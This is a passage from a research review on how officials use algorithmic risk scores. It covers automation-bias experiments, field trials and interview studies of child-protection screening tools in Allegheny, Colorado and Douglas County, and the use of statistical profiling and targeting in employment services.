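The findings conflict partly because the studies use different definitions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's Dutch studies looked for extra deference to an algorithm over a human. Sele and Chugunova did find some, since people who adjusted a recommendation changed it by about 0.9 percentiles less when it came from the algorithm. Agudo's team counted any acceptance of wrong advice, whatever the reason. Their measure would therefore count someone who accepts wrong advice equally often from humans and algorithms, while the Dutch studies would find no extra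 deference in that person.

Experience with the system probably explains more. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias occurs mainly where people have long used highly reliable systems. A pilot has seen years of correct readings before a wrong one appears, whereas participants in an experiment have used the software for only minutes. Some participants also had an explicit reason to doubt the software. In a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, they learned that a program predicting reoffending was right only 68% of the time, and few changed their predictions after seeing its estimate. A caseworker whose tool has been right for three years may behave more like the pilot, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

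The evidence on selective adherence is also less uniform than it looks. In the experiment by Gaudeul's team, professionals who received no advice relied on their own preferences just as much as those who had a system's advice. Prejudice therefore affected their choices, but the advice didn't increase its influence. Without a no-advice group, researchers can easily mistake people who ignore advice for people who follow it selectively, because both agree with it more often when it matches their preferences. Selten and his co-authors also had such a group, but left it out of their analysis because it wasn't relevant to their hypotheses. This doesn't undermine their result on trust, because officers rated the recommendation itself, but that result is weaker evidence of how the recommendation affected officers' decisions.

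### From the scenario to the office

Few of the participants in these studies were serving officials. Agudo's team defended the use of lay people by citing work by Green and Chen in which professionals behaved no differently. But the Dutch civil servants did not show the selective adherence that appeared in the earlier Dutch study, so results from lay people may overstate how much stereotypes affect officials' use of algorithmic advice.

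These experiments may overstate how independently officials judge algorithmic advice. Participants handled between 3 and 20 cases, with no backlog and no supervisor to question an override, and disagreeing with the software cost them a small bonus at most. Agudo and her co-authors modelled their task on RisCanvi, a system that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and they report that officials there disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with the 25 in 150 who accepted a planted error, because it covers every recommendation, including the correct ones. Agudo's team also notes that only 18% of the prisoners whom RisCanvi classed as high risk went on to reoffend, a figure that officials don't see on the screen when they decide whether to confirm a rating.

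## Field trials of risk scores in child protection screening

When someone calls an American hotline about suspected child abuse or neglect, the agency decides whether to screen the referral in, which sends an investigator to the family, or to screen it out. Agencies investigate about half of all referrals. Staff have only minutes to choose, as Grimon and Mills (2025) explain in *Better Together*, and know little beyond the caller's account and the agency's records. If they screen a referral out, the family often never learns that anyone reported it.

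Screeners can leave a child in danger by mistakenly screening out a report, or put a family through an unnecessary investigation by mistakenly screening one in. Several counties now show their screeners a risk score, and researchers have compared decisions and later outcomes with and without it.

### How the Allegheny tool works

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool draws on hundreds of data fields about the people named in a referral, including earlier child-welfare cases, benefit claims, criminal justice records and behavioural health services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova describe the original version in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. It used one statistical model to estimate the chance that the agency would place a child outside the home and another to estimate the chance that someone would report the child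 again. The tool converted each estimate into a number from 1 to 20, with about 5% of cases at each number. The screener saw only the highest number that either model gave for any child on the referral.

Later versions predict only removal from home. The county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that the other model lacked face validity because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

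The score is advisory for most referrals, but the highest scores come with a default decision. In the original version, a removal score of 18 or more produced the label "mandatory screen-in", though staff could still screen the referral out with a supervisor's approval. Under the county's low-risk protocol, the default for some low-scoring referrals is to screen them out, and the supervisor can override that default too.

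### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. It used the family's history, but not the current allegation, to predict removal within two years. Teams of about six workers, led by at least one supervisor, discussed each referral until they agreed. Consulting the score was optional, and no score triggered a default decision. The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. It randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown or hidden, and households kept their assignment if they were reported again. When scores were available, the teams' notes mentioned them in at least 73% of cases.

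The researchers used hospital records, which neither the teams nor the tool had, to find out what happened to the children. They analysed 3,431 children from the trial's first year, to allow time for harm to appear. The table gives hospital visits per 100 children, counted from 30 days after the referral. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Type of hospital visit | Without the score | Change with the score | 95% range of the change |
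|---|---|---|---|
| High priority, such as emergencies | 66 | −10 | −21 to +1 |
| Injury | 21 | −6 | −10.7 to −1.3 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 16.8 | −2 | −6.3 to +2.3 |
| Intentional injury | 2 | −0.7 | −1.6 to +0.2 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.3 | −0.1 | −1.0 to +0.7 |

The paper's main result is a 29% fall in injury visits, with a range of about 6% to 51%, so the benefit may have been anything from slight to very large. All five estimates are in the same direction, but diagnosed maltreatment, the most direct measure, was too rare to provide much evidence. The researchers chose their hospital outcomes before the trial and the first-year sample afterwards, though they report that the main results also hold for the full sample. They also checked whether injury visits fell because parents in the group with scores had become more reluctant to visit hospitals. Visits for cancer and COVID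 did not change, which makes that explanation less likely.

When teams had access to the score, they seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. The total number of investigations did not change, and the share of families investigated at each score did not change noticeably. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children whom teams screened in with the score available, compared with 6% without it. Children whom teams screened out with the score available also came to less harm afterwards than those screened out without it, although that result is significant only at the 10% level.

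Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history and let the teams concentrate on the new allegation. In the teams' notes, words about siblings and custody became slightly more common, as did words that distinguished the present from the past. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers chose these groups of words to fit their theory after two more open-ended analyses of the text had found no pattern. But the benefits were concentrated in complicated referrals, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty, which fits the explanation.

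An earlier draft of the paper reported that teams with the tool appeared to investigate fewer high-scoring families and more low-scoring ones than teams without it. The current version describes this shift as small and only marginally significant (p = 0.098), and traces it to 544 children whose referrals went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool. It is reasonable to leave those children out, because a score that nobody looked at can't have changed a decision, although the researchers did so after seeing the result. Neither version shows that the score pushed teams towards the families it ranked highest.

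### Two other trials

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and some received a risk score alongside the usual records. When supervisors had the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew.

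A risk score can draw officials' attention to the highest-ranked families even when officials are free to ignore it. Later referrals are weaker evidence of whether children were safer than hospital records are. Some of the fall in referrals could result directly from the extra foster placements, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might have reported. Fewer referrals could also mean less abuse, and both explanations may be true.

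Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran a trial in Douglas County, Colorado, and found only modest effects. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial assigned the tool to particular teams on particular days. A team might therefore discuss a family with the score in March and without it in June. This design is a sensible way to measure how a score changes decisions made that day, but it makes it hard to tell how the score affects a child over the following year.

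### When the displayed score was wrong

None of these trials planted errors in the scores, and doing so would be hard to justify when children's safety is at stake. In Allegheny County, however, a technical fault introduced errors. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool treated parts of a family's history as missing and displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and her co-authors later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. They studied 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

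Suppose two referrals both display a risk score of 13. One score is correct, but the other should have been 18 because the database failed to count the father's earlier cases. A screener who relied on the score alone would be equally likely to investigate either family. If screeners investigate referrals with mistakenly low scores more often than correctly scored ones displaying the same number, they must be responding to something other than the displayed score. The fault therefore lets researchers detect corrective overrides, which they can't do from ordinary override records.

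The screeners distinguished referrals whose displayed score was too low from the others. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the first group and around 30% of the second. Among the families they visited, investigators opened a case for more than half of the first group, compared with 15% of the second. Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

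The results were also weaker where the tool entered a default. Staff overrode the default and screened out 34% of all referrals labelled mandatory, and 43% of those that carried the label only because of an error. They overrode wrong labels more often, but still screened in 57% of the mislabelled referrals. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway because of what the caller had said. A later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which uses regression analysis, also finds a slight automation bias where screening out needed a supervisor's approval.

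In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. An override that corrected a wrong score may not have been the right decision for the child, and the screener may not have noticed the error. A screener who ignored the tool and judged each call on its merits would also have "corrected" many scores, since families with long histories may well have more worrying calls. But the staff as a whole were not ignoring the tool. After its introduction, the share of referrals they investigated stayed at about 45%, while the share among referrals whose recalculated score qualified for the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%.

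Screeners in the Allegheny study had unusually good conditions for catching errors. They could open the original records and find a case that the tool had missed, and they had learned the job before the score was introduced. The students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had nothing to check the model's predictions against. The Allegheny study shows that experienced officials can compensate for missing data when they have the data themselves. It provides much weaker evidence about whether they can tell when a model has drawn the wrong conclusion from correct records, or whether a screener trained with the score from her first day would disregard it.

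### Scores in the morning only

A second natural experiment also arose from a software problem. A large county in the western United States introduced a risk score in December 2021, but its case-management system could display the score only in morning screening sessions. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares sessions with and without access to the score. In each session, a lead supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour to discuss up to four referrals. They could screen a family out, send it to a formal investigation or choose a less intrusive assessment.

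According to the paper, access to the score led teams to screen in fewer low-risk referrals and to send more families to the milder assessment. The effects were small and faded over time, even as staff consulted the tool more. Staff may have already learned what the tool could teach them, or they may have looked at the score without letting it change their decisions. In the Colorado trial, by contrast, Grimon and Mills found no sign that the benefit changed over 17 months.

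Even the direction of the low-risk effect is uncertain, because the paper's accounts of it conflict. The abstract and discussion describe a fall in screen-ins, but one passage in the results attributes the overall effect to "increasing screening rates" for low-risk referrals. The estimates in an appendix table point to a fall. In one, availability of the score reduced screen-ins for the lowest-risk group by about 6 percentage points. With the full set of statistical controls, the estimate shrinks to about 4 points, and its 95% range runs from a fall of 8 to a rise of 1.

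A bigger problem is that the researchers could not tell morning from afternoon sessions before the tool's introduction, because the timestamps were unreliable. They describe their method as difference-in-differences, which means comparing how morning decisions changed after the tool arrived with how afternoon decisions changed, so that any lasting difference between the two sessions cancels out. But they acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that the unreliable timestamps made such a design impossible. After the introduction, teams screened in 48% of the cases they discussed in the morning and 37% in the afternoon, and nobody can say how much of that gap already existed. The gap also runs in the opposite direction to the reported effect, so the conclusion depends heavily on the statistical adjustments.

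Staff consulted the tool in 4,424 of 12,243 referrals (strictly, records of one child on one referral), or 36%. This figure can also mislead, because 6,379 of those records came from afternoon sessions, when the system couldn't display a score. If all the consultations took place in the morning, staff consulted the tool in about 75% of the cases where they could, which is close to the Colorado figure.

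Haim and Vaithianathan also tested whether the colour of a score affected decisions. The screen marked each score with a risk category, from green for very low to red for very high, so two families with almost the same predicted risk could appear in different colours. Most of the boundaries between categories made no difference, but families just above the threshold for red were more likely to get a formal investigation than those just below it. Teams screened in fewer families just above the threshold between very low and low risk than just below it. This is the opposite of the expected effect, and a reason for some caution about the red result too.

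Vaithianathan leads the Auckland research centre that develops such tools, including the one in the Colorado trial. The centre also supplied data and support for that trial, although outside economists ran the analysis and Princeton paid for it. A developer's involvement is a reason to want evaluations by people with no stake in the tools, particularly where the outcome depends on choices about samples and controls. It doesn't make a result wrong, however, and the small, fading effects reported in the paper do little to promote the tool.

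### Why removal from home is a disputed yardstick

Whether a score counts as right or wrong depends on what it predicts. The Colorado tools and the current Allegheny tool predict removal from home, a convenient measure because agencies record it reliably and it usually signals serious danger. In the trial county, a score of 1 meant a predicted chance of removal below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. Even a child with the highest score was predicted to be slightly more likely to stay at home than to leave. The teams' notes suggest that they discussed only the score from 1 to 20, although the screen also displayed the percentages.

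The objection is that a model trained on past removals learns which children the agency took away, which isn't the same as which children were abused. If officials overestimated the danger in some families, the model will tend to repeat the mistake. Grimon and Mills cite research indicating that child-protection workers may overestimate the danger to Black children. Leaving race out of the data, as the designers did, doesn't solve the problem, because most of the predictive power comes from earlier contact with the agency, and some families have had more contact than others for the same behaviour.

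Removal also depends on the decision that the score is supposed to guide. The agency will seldom remove a child it never investigates, however bad things are at home. If an investigator arranges effective help early, the child stays home and looks in the data like one who was never at much risk. A change in removals is therefore hard to interpret, since a rise could mean that the agency found children who needed protection or that it broke up families unnecessarily.

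The hospital data provide the best answer to these objections. In the trial's control group, where scores could not influence anyone, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. The pattern held across racial groups, and the developers had never seen those records. The score therefore contains information about harm, but this doesn't show that it measures harm equally well for every family, or that everyone with a score of 20 needs a caseworker's visit.

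### Does discretion add information or waste accuracy?

Officials in these studies often departed from the scores. One interpretation is that they had information the model lacked. The other, close to Green's view of human oversight, is that they rejected predictions that were better than their own.

Haim and Vaithianathan provide the main evidence for waste, finding that ranking families by score would have predicted removals much better than the screeners' actual decisions did. But a screener's job is to judge whether an allegation meets a legal standard, not to predict removals, and the tool doesn't use the allegation at all. Under Colorado law, staff must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score, and they are not allowed to investigate a family with a long history if the caller describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.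 A screener who follows the law in both cases will look inaccurate when judged by how well their decisions predict removals.

Hospital records allow a fairer test. If staff discretion makes screening less accurate, high-scoring children whom staff screen out should later come to more harm than other children. In the Colorado trial, this was true of teams that couldn't see the score. Among children with a score of 20 whom these teams screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, on an index combining the five kinds of hospital visit. When teams could see the score, they screened out about as many children with a score of 20, but later harm among those screened out was 0.44 standard deviations lower (p = 0.071). Teams seem to have become better at telling which high-scoring children they could safely screen out.

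Grimon and Mills then estimated what would have happened if every decision had been based on the score alone. They simulated investigating the 30% of control-group children with the highest scores, which kept the number of investigations the same. Because nobody knows how a child would have fared under the opposite decision, they had to make assumptions. For children below the cutoff whom the teams had investigated, the researchers assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. For children above the cutoff whom the teams had not investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation. Under the more realistic assumptions, average harm was still slightly lower for teams that had the score and made their own decisions. The difference was too small to rule out chance, so it doesn't prove that people improved on the algorithm. But even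 with an assumption that favoured the algorithm, the researchers found no clear gain from using the score alone.

Discretion may also have made the decisions fairer. Using the same method, Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, with no corresponding reduction in harm. The teams had their own bias, since without the score they investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. That gap largely disappeared when the teams could see the score, but the size of the gap is very uncertain because the full sample contained only 170 Black children. The evidence from Allegheny is mixed. An earlier version of *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that introducing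 the tool narrowed racial disparities. De-Arteaga and her co-authors found no significant change, but they did find that the screeners' decisions were less unequal than the algorithm's would have been.

On balance, the field evidence favours the view that staff discretion adds information, at least when staff can see both the score and the material behind it. This evidence comes mainly from one trial and one software fault. In both, staff had access to the family's records. The Colorado workers could also debate cases with colleagues and faced no penalty for ignoring the tool. An agency can't assume the same result from an official who works alone and sees only the score.

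Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that an agency could give the score a stronger role by presuming that it will investigate every high-risk referral unless the team explains why not, much as Allegheny does. That might stop a tool's influence from fading. But Grimon and Mills calculate that investigating every child with a score of 20 would have increased total investigations in their county by a fifth, with little further reduction in harm. Under Allegheny's version of the rule, an override needed a supervisor's approval, and staff left most of the wrong defaults in place.

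## Transcripts and interviews on how child welfare screeners reason with scores

A field trial can show that a risk score changed some decisions, but it rarely shows how staff interpreted the score. Two groups of researchers have studied this more directly, one by analysing recordings of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, and the other by sitting beside hotline staff in Allegheny County.

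### A screening meeting in Douglas County

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 referrals. The meetings were part of the Douglas County trial, which found only modest effects overall. The county randomly assigned some teams to use the score, so only some of the referrals had one. The transcripts record what caseworkers said while deciding, whereas interviews capture only what they remember or are willing to admit.

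Douglas County's tool, like the one Grimon and Mills tested, scored a child's likelihood of removal from home from 1 to 20 and used no information from the new report. It drew on 460 variables about the family's earlier contact with child protection and public benefits. The predicted chance of removal was less than 5% for a child with a score below 9 and 35% for a child with a score of 20.

Teams followed the same steps for each referral. They first looked up the family's history, including the parents' court records, which took about 3 minutes on average. They then read what the teacher, nurse or relative had reported (4.5 minutes) and discussed whether to investigate (just under 3 minutes). Teams with access to the score opened it only after this discussion, and were supposed to consider it before settling the decision. The average referral took 12.15 minutes (range 1 to 40), which left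 under two minutes for everything else, including the score.

### How the teams responded to the score

When the score agreed with the team's view, caseworkers noted the agreement and moved on. "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good," one of them said. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning a score that agreed with the team.

Caseworkers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. They had to decide whether to investigate, and a score such as 12 didn't favor either choice. One called it "a very neutral number", and another described middle scores as "useless". One team that was unsure about a complicated referral opened the score, but the 8 they found didn't help them decide. As in Grimon and Mills' trial, caseworkers discussed only the score and not the percentage beside it. For this team, the percentage would have shown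 a predicted chance of less than one in 20 that such a child would be removed from home. That would have been more informative than the score, though it wouldn't have settled whether the report justified an investigation.

When the score conflicted with the team's judgment, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the tool and kept their decision. Some argued that the tool gave too much weight to history. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. Others suspected that a single factor had inflated the score. In one case the parents had been sober for two weeks, and caseworkers attributed the high score to "the alcohol". Teams also pointed to facts that the tool lacked. They thought one child's score reflected old allegations against a biological parent the child didn't stay with overnight,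 and didn't account for the new step-parent living with the child.

Some of these objections were sound, but caseworkers were often guessing. Several expected a high score because a parent had a criminal record, which the tool did not use. Their three hours of training did not cover the technical details, and some admitted they had not read the materials. The screen gave no reasons for a score, so they couldn't check their guesses.

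The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, both towards investigating. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker reconsidered the child's lacerations, which might or might not have come from scratching. In the other, a team had planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable with that, and the team proposed a joint investigation to the colleagues handling the open referral.

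Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no significant association (a coefficient of −0.02, p = 0.72). They treat this as confirmation that scores rarely changed decisions, but the result supports that only weakly. Judging by the published standard error, the data are compatible with a ten-point rise in the score cutting the odds of an investigation by more than half or raising them by nearly 80%. The test also measures how far decisions agreed with scores, which doesn't show whether the scores influenced them. The transcripts are better evidence because they show what a team thought before it opened the score.

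### Opening the score last

The order of the meeting may have limited the score's influence. By the time a team opened the score, caseworkers had stated their views aloud and reached a provisional decision together, so anyone who wanted to change the decision had to reopen the discussion. In the experiment by Agudo and her co-authors, many people who judged first still gave up a correct answer when they saw wrong advice, but each of them was deciding alone. An agency that wants independent judgement might therefore choose the Douglas County procedure. If the agency bought the tool to correct its staff, the same procedure could prevent the tool from doing so.

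The transcripts may also miss some of the score's influence. Caseworkers made a game of guessing the score before they opened it, so their guesses could have affected the discussion without anyone mentioning them. They also knew that researchers were recording them, and one said, "This is why they're watching us." Eiermann and colleagues think self-censorship unlikely because the caseworkers chatted freely about their private lives, but caseworkers could do that and still be careful about how they treated an official tool. The tool was new at the time of the recordings, and the county has since updated it. Staff with more training or several years' experience of the scores might respond differently.

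### A neglect report with a score of 19

One team discussed a referral from a caller who suspected that a boy was physically neglected and poorly supervised. His score was 19, and the team screened the referral out. A caseworker argued that the score was inflated because it didn't account for the nuances of parenting. The caseworker said that nothing in the report suggested the boy was malnourished, that he had soap, "even if it's small pieces", and that he had eventually got home from school.

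The caseworker may have been right to dismiss the score of 19. If it came from old allegations that no longer mattered, dismissing it spared the family an intrusive investigation. But neglect can consist of many small failings that are each easy to excuse, and the tool was meant to bring a long history to the team's attention. If that history was why the score was high, dismissing it left the boy without help. The transcripts don't cover what happened to the children afterwards, so they can't show whether the caseworker was right.

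A team could make this argument about any referral, because the tool never used the current report and a score could always be said to have missed its details. An objection is more convincing if it rests on a claim that could turn out to be false. In Allegheny County, a screener thought a score was high because the tool had counted a child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff overrode that score, and anyone reviewing their decision could check where the father was.

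Because the Douglas County teams looked for faults only in scores that contradicted them, they were unlikely to notice a wrong score that supported a wrong decision. This resembles selective adherence, although the caseworkers had formed their view by reading the file, not from a stereotype. Their habit protected families from bad scores, but it also led teams to discount good scores that could have corrected their mistakes. In Grimon and Mills's trial, children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out without seeing the score later came to more harm than average. A team that has just screened out a child with a score of 19 therefore has good reason to reconsider.

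### Learning the Allegheny tool by guesswork

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, where the tool had been in use for about five years. The researchers also watched most of them make recommendations or decisions with the tool, 21 in total.

These screeners also guessed at scores, sometimes as a game. Most knew little about how the tool worked because the county had withheld details to stop them from manipulating it. They experimented instead, for instance by comparing scores with and without a particular relative. They correctly worked out that repeated referrals raised the score. They also believed that listing more people on a report raised it, which was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but each additional child lowered it. One supervisor saw a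 score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. Another staff member compared using the tool to religious faith.

Secrecy may not have prevented manipulation either. One participant correctly believed that the type of allegation affected the score, and was reluctant "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering them if that would raise the score unfairly.

Screeners had information the tool lacked, much of it from telephone calls. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score. A screener who has spoken to them may recognise the reports as retaliation. Kawakami and colleagues think this kind of knowledge helps explain how staff compensated for the wrong scores from the earlier software fault.

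### Pressure to agree

Staff in Allegheny County also had reasons to follow a score they didn't believe. They knew an analytics team discussed overrides of the mandatory screen-in label at monthly meetings. Nobody had told them how many overrides were too many, but they felt they had exceeded the limit in some months. Some said they occasionally agreed with the tool against their own judgement. "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool," one explained.

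Each override of a mandatory label required a written explanation on a form. The form was partly meant to collect feedback on bad scores, but staff who used it that way said the replies, when they got any, tended to explain why the score was right. Staff thought they disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they had given up on improving it.

There was also pressure to screen referrals out. The investigators who visited families didn't see the score and complained about cases that seemed pointless. A supervisor screened out a referral with a score of 13 partly to avoid adding to the investigators' workload.

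One screener said the tool had never changed their recommendations, but the researchers then watched this person switch from screening a referral out to screening it in after seeing a high score. "I have to recommend it," the screener said, although the score was below the mandatory level. Interviews alone would have missed this contradiction, which is also a reason not to take the Douglas County caseworkers' statements about their own independence entirely at face value.

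Staff in both counties disregarded middle scores, so the habit isn't limited to staff using a new tool. But all four Allegheny supervisors and some screeners said they used the score when unsure, and one screener followed it more often when in a hurry. Monitoring and default decisions may explain much of the difference between the counties, since the Douglas County tool required no particular decision. This can't be known for sure from only two offices, studied by different methods at different stages of the tool's use.

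### Racial disparities

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) uses interviews from the same visits to Allegheny County in July 2021. It also compares the staff's decisions between 2016 and 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. Under that policy, the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points, compared with an actual gap of 9.

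After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives their revised figures for referrals on which staff had discretion.

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
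| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The interviews suggest one reason for the smaller gap. Staff asked whether an old record mattered to the present allegation. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, quotes a worker who dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier. If Black families have more of these records, ignoring the irrelevant ones narrows the gap even when staff aren't thinking about race.

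The figures support a modest version of the claim. Staff prevented the disparity that the tool alone would have created, but the gap hardly changed from what it was before the tool arrived. A smaller gap doesn't prove good judgement either, because any decisions that follow the score only loosely will tend to narrow it, and tossing a coin for each child would remove it altogether. The researchers chose the cutoff of 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as staff ordered, but in the revised data the cutoff would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, while staff investigated about 47%. However, the original analysis found a larger gap for the tool at every cutoff from 10 upwards.

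Before the revision, the tool alone appeared 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the staff. With the new data, it was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analysis shows which was better.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that screeners ended up mitigating the biases of a tool meant to help them. That is a fair criticism of the Allegheny tool, but a score can also reduce bias in its users' decisions. In Grimon and Mills' trial, access to the score appeared to reduce racial disparities among children at low predicted risk.

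### New and experienced screeners

The study of the Allegheny software fault left open whether people who had learned the job with the tool would notice its errors. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) examined 28,736 referrals handled by 76 screeners. They included 11 seniors who had worked there before the tool was introduced, 16 juniors who had started afterward, and 49 temporary staff.

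Junior screeners compensated for mistakenly low scores about as well as senior screeners did. For referrals without a mandatory label, screen-in rates in all three groups were about 14 or 15 percentage points higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct, after adjusting for the displayed score and case details. Supervisors made the final decisions, so they may account for some of this compensation.

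But juniors' decisions also followed the score more closely than seniors' did. With other recorded details held equal, the chance of an investigation was 1.1 percentage points higher for each extra point on the score among juniors, and 0.8 higher among seniors. Over the whole scale from 1 to 20, that amounts to about 21 percentage points for juniors and 15 for seniors. Juniors also screened in fewer families overall, and at a score of 13, about the average, their rate was roughly 6 percentage points lower.

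Juniors followed the score more closely than seniors did, which fits the idea that people who have never done the job without a score rely on it more. But supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of the difference. Temporary staff, who used the tool less regularly than juniors, followed the score no more closely than seniors did. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable measure of maltreatment, so they couldn't say whether juniors or seniors made better decisions. They urge agencies to preserve the knowledge of experienced staff when introducing an algorithm. Turnover in call screening is high, so an office may soon have nobody who has screened calls without a score.

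## Trials and override records from employment services

Child-protection screeners mostly choose between two options, but job counsellors usually have more. They may be able to offer language courses, computer training, subsidised jobs or help with applications, or they can let the jobseeker keep searching without any of these. The evidence on how counsellors use software for this choice seems contradictory. Swiss caseworkers hardly used the statistical predictions they received, whereas Polish counsellors almost never changed the category their software computed.

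### Predicting risk and predicting effect

Software can help employment services choose a programme for a jobseeker by profiling or by targeting. Profiling predicts how a person will fare without a programme, typically by estimating her risk of long-term unemployment, and the service gives the most help to people at the highest risk. Statistical targeting predicts how she would fare under each programme and recommends the one with the best predicted result.

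Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, define the difference between profiling and targeting mathematically. Let *X* be everything the service has on record about a jobseeker, and *Y*ᵣ her outcome under programme *r*, where *r* = 0 means no programme. Profiling estimates the average *Y*₀ among people with the same *X*. Targeting estimates the average *Y*ᵣ for every available *r* and recommends the programme with the highest average.

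Suppose a service has one place on a course and two jobseekers. Anna would work for two of the next 12 months with or without the course. Beata would work for five months without it and eight with it. Under profiling, Anna gets the place because her prospects are worse, although the course won't help her. Under targeting, Beata gets it because she would gain three months of work, but Anna is left without a place. In practice, the two methods could often select different people. Behncke and colleagues cite research in which the risk of long-term unemployment was not closely related to how much a programme helped.

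### How well caseworkers choose and predict

In *What is the value added by caseworkers?* (2005), Lechner and Smith examined how well Swiss caseworkers assigned unemployed people to programmes in 1998, judging each assignment by its effect on the person's chance of having a job afterwards. The caseworkers achieved roughly the same employment rate as random assignment would have. Statistical rules based on the jobseekers' recorded characteristics did substantially better, even when limited to the places available.

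The result for the rules is an estimate because no office had followed them. Lechner and Smith compared similar people who had taken different programmes. This comparison can mislead if caseworkers chose programmes using information missing from the records, such as a person's motivation. The records were unusually detailed, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Caseworkers also have little opportunity to learn which programmes work. Each sees only her own clients and often loses track of them once they leave the register. A client who finds a job and loses it again may return to a different caseworker or office.

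Employment wasn't every caseworker's main goal. In a survey reported by Behncke and colleagues, around 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their primary aim for low-qualified jobseekers was to improve the client's personal situation, while 35% named long-term reintegration and 25% a rapid return to work. Swiss law strongly favours a rapid return and gives no weight to personal wellbeing. A caseworker who sends demoralised clients on a course to give them some structure may be disregarding the law's priorities, but isn't necessarily bad at predicting who will find work.

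Caseworkers also do more than choose programmes. Many Swedish offices assign jobseekers to caseworkers by date of birth, so different caseworkers get similar clients. *What makes a good caseworker?* (Cederlöf, Söderström and Vikström, 2021) used this to compare caseworkers and found sizeable differences in their effect on job finding. Those with two years' experience did better than those with less. Some caseworkers are evidently good at getting people into work, and this might be true even if they chose programmes no better than chance.

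Van den Berg, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting re-employment*, compared three predictions about the same newly unemployed people. The jobseekers estimated their own chance of finding work within six months, their caseworkers said whether they expected them to do so, and a machine-learning model made a prediction from administrative records. The study judged these predictions by whether they came true, so it tested profiling, not knowledge of which course would help a jobseeker.

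According to *Predicting re-employment*, the jobseekers' own assessments sometimes contained information that the model had missed, as did the caseworkers' assessments to a lesser extent. This is plausible, since a jobseeker may know that she has an interview next week or plans to move, and administrative records may contain neither fact. If so, a caseworker who asks about her plans will probably improve on the score more than one who only rereads the file.

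### The Swiss trial

In 2005 the Swiss government paid for a trial of statistical targeting in 21 employment offices. Behncke and colleagues randomly assigned 146 caseworkers to receive predictions and 137 to work without them. Before assigning them, they excluded managers, specialists and caseworkers who said they didn't want to take part. These exclusions should, if anything, have favoured the software.

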